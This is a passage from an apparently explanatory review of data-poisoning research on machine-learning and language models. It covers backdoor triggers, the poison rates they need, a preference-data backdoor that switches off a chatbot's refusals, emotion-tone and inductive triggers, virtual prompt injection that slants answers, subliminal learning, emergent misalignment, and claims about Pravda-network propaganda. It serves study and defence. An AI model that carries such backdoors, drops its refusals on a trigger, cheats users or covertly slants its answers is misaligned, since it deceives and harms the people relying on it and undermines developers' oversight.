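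The loose backdoor also passes the ordinary test, but somebody writing about grey herons may activate it by accident. The damaged filter lets through 20% of spam whether or not it contains the trigger, so the trigger makes no difference. An attack success rate means little without a baseline, so *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records how well each model did its task before and after poisoning.

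### Why training installs a backdoor

A simple text classifier shows how the trigger gets its power. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used one to work out which poisoned examples would have the most effect. Applied to the spam filter, the classifier gives each word or phrase a weight, multiplies it by the number of times the phrase appears, and adds up the results to get a score s. The probability that the message is legitimate is then

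P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The attacker adds spam messages that contain "blue heron" and labels them legitimate. Each one changes the phrase's weight by

step size × number of times the phrase appears × (1 − P)

Suppose the other words in a poisoned message give it a score of −4, so P is about 2%. The phrase appears once, its weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The first poisoned message raises the weight by almost 0.1. If the other weights stay fixed, about 50 such messages raise it to 4, which offsets the spam words and brings P to 50%. Each further message raises the weight by a smaller amount as P approaches 100%.

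The phrase's count is zero in every clean message, so training on clean messages doesn't change its weight, however many there are. The weights of the other words in the poisoned messages also shift towards "legitimate", but those words appear in genuine spam too, which shifts their weights back. The phrase is the only part of the poisoned messages that always appears with the false label, so clean messages don't offset its shift.

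This helps explain how Souly and colleagues could plant a backdoor with 250 documents in models trained on very different amounts of clean text. The simple filter exaggerates the effect, though, because in a neural network the weights that respond to the trigger are also used for other tasks, so clean training can gradually change them.

A neural network also has no ready-made weight for the trigger, so it must learn to detect it. Gu and colleagues imagined adding a second network that overrides the first network's answer when it detects the trigger. An attacker can't change the victim's architecture, so they asked whether an ordinary network had enough spare capacity to do both jobs.

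One of their attacks tested this well. The trigger was meant to make a classifier of handwritten digits read every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. If the classifier normally reads the digits correctly, adding a fixed amount to each digit's score can't produce this result. Turning a 3 into a 4 requires adding more to the score for 4 than to the score for 3, and the same holds for every other step, including 9 to 0, so the additions would have to keep increasing all the way round the circle, which is impossible. The network has to combine the trigger with the digit it has recognised. It gave the intended wrong digit on more than 99% of images with the trigger. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the attack.

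### Backdoors in image classifiers

The triggers in these digit experiments were a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and put them into the training set. They found filters in the trained network that responded specifically to the trigger.

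The researchers trained a traffic-sign detector on 8,612 American images, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger. Each version classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. They also put a sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

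The backdoored detectors' average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. But with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A tester who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious, but wouldn't have learned what the trigger was.

The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the detector on clean Swedish signs. The yellow square then cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while a detector trained without the backdoor lost only 2.5 percentage points.

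*BadNets* is stronger evidence that an ordinary network can contain a backdoor than that poisoned data alone will create one. It assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the step size or batch size to make the attack work. They also used a lot of poisoned data, and describe the digit attack as succeeding when such data made up "only 10%" of the training set.

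*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gave the attacker much less control. The attacker could add images to a face recognition system's training set but knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. The attacker wanted the system to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a chosen person.

The dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding 57 images of people with purple sunglasses, all labelled as the target, gave an attack success rate of about 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, close to the 97.83% of a model trained without the poisoned images. Other glasses never activated the backdoor, which is equivalent to perfect near-trigger accuracy. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the sunglasses attack with 97.8% clean accuracy and 100% attack success.

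The 57 poisoned images were only about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would be about a tenth of the images carrying an average target's name, since the average person in the dataset had around 470 images. Chen and colleagues' training program also drew the same number of images for each person in every pass, so how often it drew poisoned images depended on their share of the target's images rather than their share of the full 600,000.

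The choice of trigger mattered a great deal. In one version of the attack, the researchers blended the glasses into the training images so faintly that a reviewer would struggle to see them, then used the full-strength glasses to trigger the backdoor. Purple sunglasses worked more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned images. Large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time, probably because they changed less of the face.

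Chen and colleagues' smallest attack needed only five images, all slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph labelled as someone else. In all ten repetitions, the model misidentified the original photograph and all 20 new noisy copies. They call this a backdoor too, but it is closer to single-target poisoning, because the trigger is the photograph itself and the attacker can't add it to someone else's picture.

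### Instruction tuning

A backdoor in an image classifier affects one task, but language models do many, so Wan and colleagues tested whether poisoning the data for some tasks would affect the others. They trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting toxic language, with about 500 examples from each. They put poisoned examples into five of these datasets to make the model judge any text containing the trigger, the name "James Bond", as positive.

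They tested the models on negative texts from 13 tasks that were not part of the training, with the name inserted. After training on 100 negative texts falsely labelled as positive, about 2% of the training set, a 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of the test texts as positive. With 100 correctly labelled positive texts instead, the rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%. Correct labels make the attack harder because the rest of a positive text already predicts its label, so the model learns a weaker link between the name and the label.

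Wan and colleagues chose their poisoned examples with the weight formula above in mind, looking for texts that mentioned the name often and that another model judged strongly negative. On new sentiment tasks, 100 randomly chosen examples did better than the selected ones, at 83.8% against 69.2%. On toxicity tasks, which varied more, the selected examples did much better than random ones, at 70.7% against 37.7%.

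The model also learned the ordinary task before the backdoor. After two passes through the data, validation accuracy was 4.5% below its final level, but the attack worked only 21.4% of the time. This fits the explanation from the simple filter. Once the model has learned what negative texts look like, the poisoned examples are among those it still gets wrong, and further training reduces that error by teaching the model to use the name.

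In a more ambitious experiment, the researchers tried to make the model fail at any task whose input contained the trigger. They poisoned some of the 756 training tasks and tested the model on 119 others. The attack needed poisoned examples from a variety of tasks. With 756 poisoned examples concentrated in two tasks, the trigger lowered the score on new tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. The drop grew to between 42.9 and 46 points when the same number of examples was spread across 36 tasks.

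The model was trained on poisoned examples to repeat the trigger phrase. On the new tasks, it often produced a single character or nothing at all, and its outputs averaged two characters, but this still achieved the attack's purpose.

Model size had no consistent effect. In the sentiment and toxicity experiments the larger models were easier to poison, but in the any-task experiment the trigger lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25. A famous name is an unusual trigger because ordinary users will type it without knowing about the attack. An attacker who wants that to happen can use the backdoor to skew what the model says about a subject.

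### Preference data

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger that would switch off a chatbot's refusals for any harmful request. Their attacker is one of the people who compare pairs of answers. This person writes harmful prompts that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as better. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr added the word to some of the prompts in an existing set of comparisons and swapped which answer to those prompts was marked as better.

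The poison has to get through two steps, the training of the reward model and the reinforcement learning that uses the reward model's scores. The first step was easy to attack. Without poison, a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave the safer answer the higher score about 73% of the time, with or without the secret word. When the word was present, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) reduced this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% reduced it to 28.2%.

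Poisoning more of the data than that had little further effect, because the trigger already reversed nearly all of the reward model's preferences. The model was right on about 74% of clean comparisons, so reversing every preference would lower its accuracy to about 26%. Its accuracy on clean comparisons did not fall even when a tenth of the data was poisoned.

The chatbot was much harder to attack. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100 of them, in chatbots with both 7 and 13 billion parameters. In this second step the attacker can't write the chatbot's answers. The reward model gives a harmful answer a high score if the prompt contains the secret word, but training can't reinforce such an answer until the chatbot produces one. More poison helps by adding prompts on which this can happen. A 3% rate was enough when the training program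 went through the prompts twice, although the backdoor was then weaker, or when the attack covered only one topic, such as murder.

The 5% figure depends on the set-up. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers would reuse the same prompts in both steps and wouldn't check for malicious marks. Both assumptions help the attacker. But they had to use answers written by other models, so they couldn't test an attacker who chose prompts with the victim's own model in mind.

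They also tuned models directly on the poisoned answers, without reinforcement learning, and found that the trigger then failed on new prompts and topics. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the backdoor generalize. Later results cast doubt on this as a general rule. Souly and colleagues used only supervised tuning on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and got a trigger that worked on harmful questions the model had not seen in tuning.

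For every poisoned example in their tuning set, Souly and colleagues included a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. This teaches the model to answer harmful questions only when the trigger is present. The tuned model kept refusing them when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. The two studies used different models and different data, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. Other researchers have planted backdoors in agents that run commands, and have built "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour survives safety training.

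### Emotion as a trigger

If a trigger is a fixed word, a defender can in principle search for it. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tone of a request could be the trigger instead. They sorted emotions by pleasantness and intensity, then had another language model rewrite a small share of ordinary instructions in a chosen tone, such as angry and urgent or cold and detached, without changing the task. The model wrote eight versions of each instruction, and they kept the one closest in meaning to the original. They paired every rewritten instruction with the attacker's response.

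Poisoning about 1% of the tuning data, or 364 instructions in the main experiment, gave an attack success rate of at least 98.25% on every task tested, across four models with about 7 billion parameters each. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned models mostly performed about as well as models tuned without poison. This comparison is essential for the instruction-following task, because the test counted only answers that closely matched a reference answer, and even the unpoisoned models passed less than a fifth of the time.

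The best evidence that tone was the trigger comes from a test with 200 instructions. Emotional versions of these instructions set off the backdoor 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the emotion. When Liu and colleagues rewrote those versions to remove the emotion, the rate fell to zero.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models were just reacting to capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji. Removing these from the emotional instructions left the attack success rate at 93.1%, so the models had clearly learned something about the wording. But adding all three to neutral instructions set off the backdoor 45.3% of the time on average, and 65.6% of the time in Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. Liu and colleagues call these features by-products of emotional expression. They also say the features can't trigger the backdoor on their own, but these results show that they can.

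A fixed string is not always easier to learn. In the same experiments, a short meaningless fragment inserted at random places in the instructions worked at most 1% of the time, while a fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned instruction worked more than 98% of the time. Both triggers were fixed strings, so that alone can't explain the fragment's failure. Its position and how noticeable it was may both have mattered.

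Abstract triggers have limits. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in one language did not carry over to others in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported nearly perfect transfer in larger models. An emotional trigger also goes off by accident, since real users get angry. If 1% of users wrote in the trigger's tone, a test on 2,000 real messages would include about 20 that set it off, but a test using only calm, neutral instructions could miss the backdoor completely.

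### Inductive backdoors

In all these attacks, the poisoned data contained examples of the trigger together with roughly the behaviour the attacker wanted. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) left the trigger, the phrase "Apple iPhone", out of its poisoned examples. The aim was to make a language model write negatively whenever the phrase came up. With 150 poisoned examples, nearly 20% of the model's outputs about it were negative.

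In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described a more extreme case, which they call an inductive backdoor. Neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the tuning data, and the model infers both from a pattern in the examples and from what it learned before tuning.

Suppose an attacker tunes a model to answer as a character from a famous novel, with a chapter number at the start of each prompt. The tuning examples cover only chapters 1 to 9, in which the character is honest and kind, and so are all the answers. In chapter 10, the character becomes a swindler. The model learned the plot in pretraining, so when a prompt starts with "Chapter 10", it tries to cheat the user.

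The simple spam filter can't explain this. "Chapter 10" never appears in the tuning data, so tuning would never change the weight the filter gives that phrase. A large language model doesn't treat each chapter number as an unrelated symbol. Training on chapters 1 to 9 can strengthen a general rule to act as this character does at this point in the story, and that rule also covers chapter 10.

The definition still fits, because it compares models' behaviour and doesn't depend on what was in their training data. The tuned model behaves normally on ordinary prompts but cheats when given "Chapter 10", which the same model without this tuning would presumably treat as just a heading. The tuned model also meets Li and colleagues' criterion that a condition in the input controls the abnormal behaviour.

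One objection, that this makes the term too broad, fails because the comparison with f₀ excludes ordinary learned rules that depend on the input. For example, a model trained on clean data also answers in French when the user writes in French, and nobody calls that a backdoor. A stronger objection is that nobody may have planned the behaviour. Someone could build the same dataset because they liked the novel and never think about chapter 10. That would be an accident, like the joke posted on a forum, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

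A rule the model has inferred can still be a backdoor, provided that the attacker intended the result and clean training would not have produced it. Generalisation doesn't disqualify it, because every useful backdoor generalises to some extent. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses trigger worked on new faces, Wan and colleagues' trigger worked on new tasks, and Liu and colleagues' emotional trigger worked on sentences the model had never seen. In the inductive case, the trigger and the behaviour themselves also come from generalisation.

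The measures are harder to apply than the definition. To measure near-trigger accuracy, the tester has to know which inputs should leave the backdoor off. "Chapter 9" looks almost the same as "Chapter 10" but should produce honest answers, while "Chapter 11" may also produce cheating if the character is still a swindler. The attacker also has less control, since the model might infer a different rule, such as always being kind. The attacker can measure the attack success rate by trying the missing chapter. A developer who doesn't know about the rule has to work out which missing input to try, and won't find the trigger by searching the tuning data.

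## Skewing what a model says about a subject

Skewing gives a model a lasting bias towards a product, a politician or a false story, which appears whenever anyone asks about the subject. For an attacker who wants to influence ordinary users, this is more useful than a secret trigger, which those users will never type.

### How a skew differs from other damage

Let S be a set of questions about the subject, and let s(y) measure how strongly an answer y favours the attacker's position. With f for the poisoned model and f₀ for the clean one, as before,

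skew = average over x in S of [s(f(x)) − s(f₀(x))]

The comparison with f₀ matters because clean models are slanted too. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, found that an unpoisoned chatbot was positive about Joe Biden in 82.5% of its answers. An attacker who lowered that to 50% would skew the model by 32.5 percentage points, even though the poisoned model might look more balanced.

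A skew shifts a model's answers about one subject in one direction, unlike a general loss of accuracy, which produces errors in many directions across many subjects. A skew may not involve any errors, since mentioning only certain true facts can slant an answer.

The line between a skew and a backdoor is less clear. Yan and colleagues taught a model to speak badly of OpenAI whenever a user asked about the company. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) class this as a backdoor with "OpenAI" as the trigger. Yan and colleagues also call it a backdoor, but they add that strictly speaking it is targeted poisoning, because the supposed trigger is the subject of the question.

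One way to tell a skew from a backdoor is to reword the question. If the model is just as negative about "the company that makes ChatGPT" as it is about "OpenAI", it has a skew. If only the name "OpenAI" produces the negative answers, it has a backdoor, though one that users will trigger all the time.

### Repeating a false claim

The simplest way to skew a language model is to publish the same false claim many times. Suppose a training set contains n sentences that end with a true word and m sentences that start the same way but end with a false one. If the model gives the false word a probability of r and the true word the rest, its average loss on these endings is

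−[n ln(1 − r) + m ln r] / (n + m)

which is smallest at r = m / (n + m). To give the false word a 20% chance, the attacker needs a quarter as many false sentences as there are true ones. That means 50,000 false sentences on a subject with 200,000 true ones, but only 10 on a subject with 40.

The size of the whole training set doesn't appear in this formula, so poison that makes up a tiny part of the set can still be a large share of what the model learns about an obscure subject. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, because they also learn from related statements and may associate a claim with one kind of web page. What users see also depends on how the chatbot picks its words. If it always picks the likeliest one, a false word with a 20% chance never appears, but one with a 60% chance appears every time.

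*Layer of Truth* (2025) trains a pretrained model further on statements of selected facts, varying the share of false statements from a tenth to all of them. It measures belief by which of two endings, one true and one false, the model prefers. This design isolates the effect of the share, but the extra training data contains only statements of those facts. An attacker on the open web would struggle to write half of everything published about a well-known fact.

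Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) tested much smaller doses in a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced some of the text with AI-generated medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of press coverage, reports that when false claims about vaccines made up 0.01% of the training data, over 10% of the model's answers contained wrong information. At 0.001%, over 7% of the answers were harmful. Clean models also give some harmful answers, so the poison can't account for all of that 7%.

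Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under $100 to generate. Poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens would require 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. The price covers only generating the articles, which the attacker would still have to get into the training set.

The poisoned models scored normally on the standard medical benchmarks. As with single-target poisoning, a few wrong answers probably changed the average too little to notice. To find the harm, Alber and colleagues had clinicians review passages written by the models, without telling the clinicians which model wrote each one.

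The team also built a screen that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, a measure called sensitivity. At that rate, if 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would catch about 64 and miss about 6. Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, though. If the screen also flagged a tenth of the 930 harmless answers, a reviewer would have 93 false alarms to sort through. The screen also doesn't change the model's weights, so the skew returns if someone runs the model without it.

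### What a direct question can miss

A developer who suspects that a model has learned a false claim could ask the model about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how much this reveals. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and trained matched models on true statements. In direct comparisons, the poisoned models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

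Tian and Rizoiu then had the models use the same facts in a game. A fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. Its only clues were the model's answers to seven questions, each asking whether the capital was one of four named cities. The poisoned models led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched models did. So a model that fails every direct question may still do much less damage than those failures suggest when something else relies on its answers.

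In Google's Gemma-2-9B, correct picks fell by 26.4 points, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. A mixture of answers, some fitting the true capital and some the false one, can lead the model to pick a third city.

Direct questions can also fail to reveal poisoning. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the matched model led the program to the true capital and the poisoned model led it to the false one.

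Comparing a poisoned model only with the original can overstate the poison's effect, as Tian and Rizoiu's results on general benchmarks show. On 14,042 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a model poisoned with false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original. A model given the same amount of extra training on true statements lost almost as much, and the remaining gap of 0.31 points was small enough to be chance.

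Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu gave a model a short run of extra training in which 100 passages from these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens, and repeated the run three times.

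They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts never mentioned arson. The three runs trained on the posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12, so the exact rate is uncertain.

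Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13. A developer who searched the answers for the false number would have missed more than half of them. Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately to see which had taught the model the false claim. Passages that said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, produced the claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages that correctly referred to charges but gave the wrong number never produced it.

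Training on the truth afterwards didn't always undo the damage. In one version of the capitals experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones. After correction, the poisoned models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they led the program to it in only 10.8% of games. Guessing would have achieved 12.5%, and clean models given the same correction achieved 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models achieved 82.7%. The severe failure may therefore depend on the model seeing no true statements about those capitals while it learned the false ones.

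### Slanted answers in tuning data

An attacker who can add examples to a tuning set can skew what a model says about a subject without stating anything false. Yan and colleagues call their method virtual prompt injection, because the tuned model behaves as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's question. They had ChatGPT write questions about a subject. They then gave a second model each question along with an instruction to be subtly more negative, or more positive, about the subject. Finally, they deleted the instruction and kept the question and the slanted answer as a training example.

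The poisoned model was Alpaca, an early chatbot that Stanford researchers made by tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples. Replacing 52 of those examples, or 0.1%, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. Replacing 26 raised it to 26%. The effect levelled off at about 520 examples, or 1%, perhaps because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for a slanted answer.

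The table gives the results at a 1% poison rate. Each percentage is the share of answers to 200 questions that ChatGPT rated as having the intended slant.

| Subject and intended slant | Clean model | Poisoned model | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | 44.5 |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | 66 |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | 22 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | 10.5 |
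| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | 15 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | 37.5 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest subject to slant negatively because the pretraining data already contained so much debate about it, while OpenAI was new and easy to redefine. This would fit the formula for repeated claims, but their results point to another explanation. When instructed to be negative, the model that wrote the slanted answers was negative about abortion only 34% of the time, compared with 76.5% for OpenAI. The poisoned chatbot came close to these rates on both subjects, so the limit may have been how often the first model wrote negative answers.

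The slanted examples worked best when they were about the chosen subject. When Yan and colleagues attached the same instruction to random questions instead, only 10.5% of answers about Biden were negative. The poisoned model answered general instructions about as well as before, and its answers on similar subjects hardly changed. However, the quality of its answers about Biden, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The teacher's answers fell in quality by about the same amount when it followed the instruction, so the slant itself seems to have caused the drop.

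Yan and colleagues also tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on slanted examples through the company's tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. All of these models are several generations old, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems, but the method doesn't depend on any particular model.

### Traits that the examples never state

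A reviewer who read Yan and colleagues' examples might notice that they were all negative about the same person. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the examples don't mention the subject at all. In the design that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They tune a "student" model on those numbers alone. The student sometimes shows the same preference, naming the cat as its favourite animal and working cat puns into its answers.

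A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this could happen. Its output on number tasks is w₁ + w₂, and its fondness for cats is w₁. The teacher and the student both start with both weights at 0. The teacher's w₁ is then raised to 1, so its number output and its fondness for cats are both 1. Training adjusts the student until its number output matches the teacher's. Both weights affect that output equally, so both rise to 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's fondness for cats, although its training data contained only numbers.

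If a different student's fondness for cats is w₁ − w₂, the same training leaves it at 0. So in the toy example, the trait transfers only if the teacher and student link numbers and cats in similar ways, which is most likely if they started out as the same model. An attacker would therefore need to know which model the victim was going to tune. The toy example is only an analogy, because the real teacher got its trait from a prompt, not from changed weights.

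Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer who tunes all the weights would face much less risk. The OpenAI results can't settle the matter because the company doesn't publish how its tuning service works.

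Emergent misalignment is a related effect in which the tuning data visibly contains bad behaviour in one narrow area, and the model then misbehaves in other areas too. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that chatbots tuned to write code with security holes also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions.

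Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to find one that would teach the narrow task equally well with less of the wider damage. They found no strong example, but they did find that a model's internal activity on a question before tuning could help predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. Tuning also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and unrelated test questions. This suggests that the narrow examples change something the model uses across many subjects, and that the earlier training partly determines where the change appears.

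Emergent misalignment fits the definition of a skew only loosely, because it has no single subject. It would also serve an attacker poorly, since the attacker can't choose which answers go wrong and ordinary safety tests may well catch some of them. It is probably more important as a warning to developers, who could cause it by accident with a badly chosen tuning set.

### Has the Pravda network skewed chatbots?

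These results all come from experiments. The best-known claim that someone has skewed chatbots in real use concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The network copies its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

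The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots in March, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, which also puts the network's 2024 output at over 3.6 million articles. American Sunlight Project researchers write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found some major chatbots citing the network.

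These findings don't show that the network changed any model's weights. Most of these chatbots can search the web, and a chatbot that cites a page has probably merely retrieved it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy nevertheless describes the articles as entering the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard itself, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), said the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which would not be data poisoning.

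Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test that April. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the sites to support a false claim.

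Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. All 34 references to the network came in answers to prompts about narrow or obscure claims, and none in answers to prompts about widely debunked stories. They therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages, so the chatbot relies on whatever else the search finds.

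The pattern they found fits both explanations. Poisoned training data would also have most effect on thinly covered subjects, because there would be fewer true statements to counteract it. Their claim that successful grooming would have produced references across all kinds of prompt therefore doesn't follow.

Their figures also leave most of the false answers unexplained. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim (13.5% of its 104 answers), but nearly all the links to the network came from Copilot. The study can't show whether Gemini found the claims on other sites, made them up, or learned them from its training data. The 416 answers also came from only 13 different prompts, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. The study's low rate is good evidence that users seldom met this propaganda in the spring of 2025, but weaker evidence about how it reached them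 when they did.

Other tests could separate the two routes more clearly.

| Test | Expected result if search is the source | Expected result if training is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model with search switched off | The claim disappears | The claim remains |
| Ask about a false story published after training ended | The chatbot can repeat it | The chatbot can't repeat it, except by chance |
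| Ask about a false story no longer online | The chatbot can't repeat it, except by chance | The chatbot may still repeat it |
| Train a matched model without the network's pages | No difference with search switched off | The claim becomes rarer |

Some chatbots will agree with almost any claim that a question assumes, so each test needs control questions about similar invented claims that the network never published. A distinctive mistake would be especially useful evidence. The network translates articles in bulk, and if a model without search repeated a misspelt name found only in those translations, it would almost certainly have learned the misspelling in training.

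### Is large-scale propaganda data poisoning?

The argument that this is data poisoning has three premises. The publishers intend their text to change what models learn, the text gets into training sets, and changing training data in order to change a model is poisoning, whatever the method. Whether the training changes the model's answers matters only for showing that the poisoning worked.

The best evidence of the publishers' intention is how few people visit the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them, which makes little sense for a campaign aimed at readers. But low traffic also fits a campaign aimed at search engines, and through them at chatbots that search the web. Alyukov and colleagues say Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so the millions of articles may be partly for show. The American Sunlight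 Project's researchers refer only to "potential intent".

Whether the text gets into training sets depends on the developers' filters. A developer can block 150 known websites by address and remove duplicate articles. But if filters stopped 99.9% of 3.6 million articles, 3,600 would still get through. Propagandists can also post on other people's sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attempt to plant a public comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into a training set. Some propaganda probably gets in, but outsiders can't check this for commercial models whose training data is secret.

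The definition arguably covers too much. A doctor who corrects the dose in an online encyclopedia, hoping that chatbots will learn the right one, has also changed training data to change a model. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this problem by defining poisoning as an attack. One test is whether the developer would reject the text after learning why someone wrote it. Most developers would keep the doctor's correction and throw out the propaganda. Advertising is harder to classify, because a developer might accept an honest product page but not a thousand fake reviews.

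The weakest premise is that the training changes the model's answers. The bushfire experiment shows that real propaganda can do this, but its posts made up 1.76% of the tokens in a short final run, with little later training to dilute them. Graf and colleagues planted opinions about brands during pretraining and found that the resulting preference faded after instruction tuning, especially in larger models. A commercial model also learns from much reliable reporting on any major war. If the Pravda network has skewed such a model through training, the effect is most likely to appear in minor stories that hardly anyone else has covered.

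## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Until late 2025, research on poisoning pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. One example that Souly and colleagues cite is *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. In theoretical work, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) note in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that earlier proofs mostly required the attacker either to poison a substantial share of the data or to know all of it.

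If an attack has to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. That comes to 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If each document has 1,680 tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the training data would take about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one.

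The 2024 experiment couldn't test this because it trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a fixed share of poisoned data was also a fixed number of poisoned examples.

### The 72 pretrained models

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random in the data, for 72 models in total.

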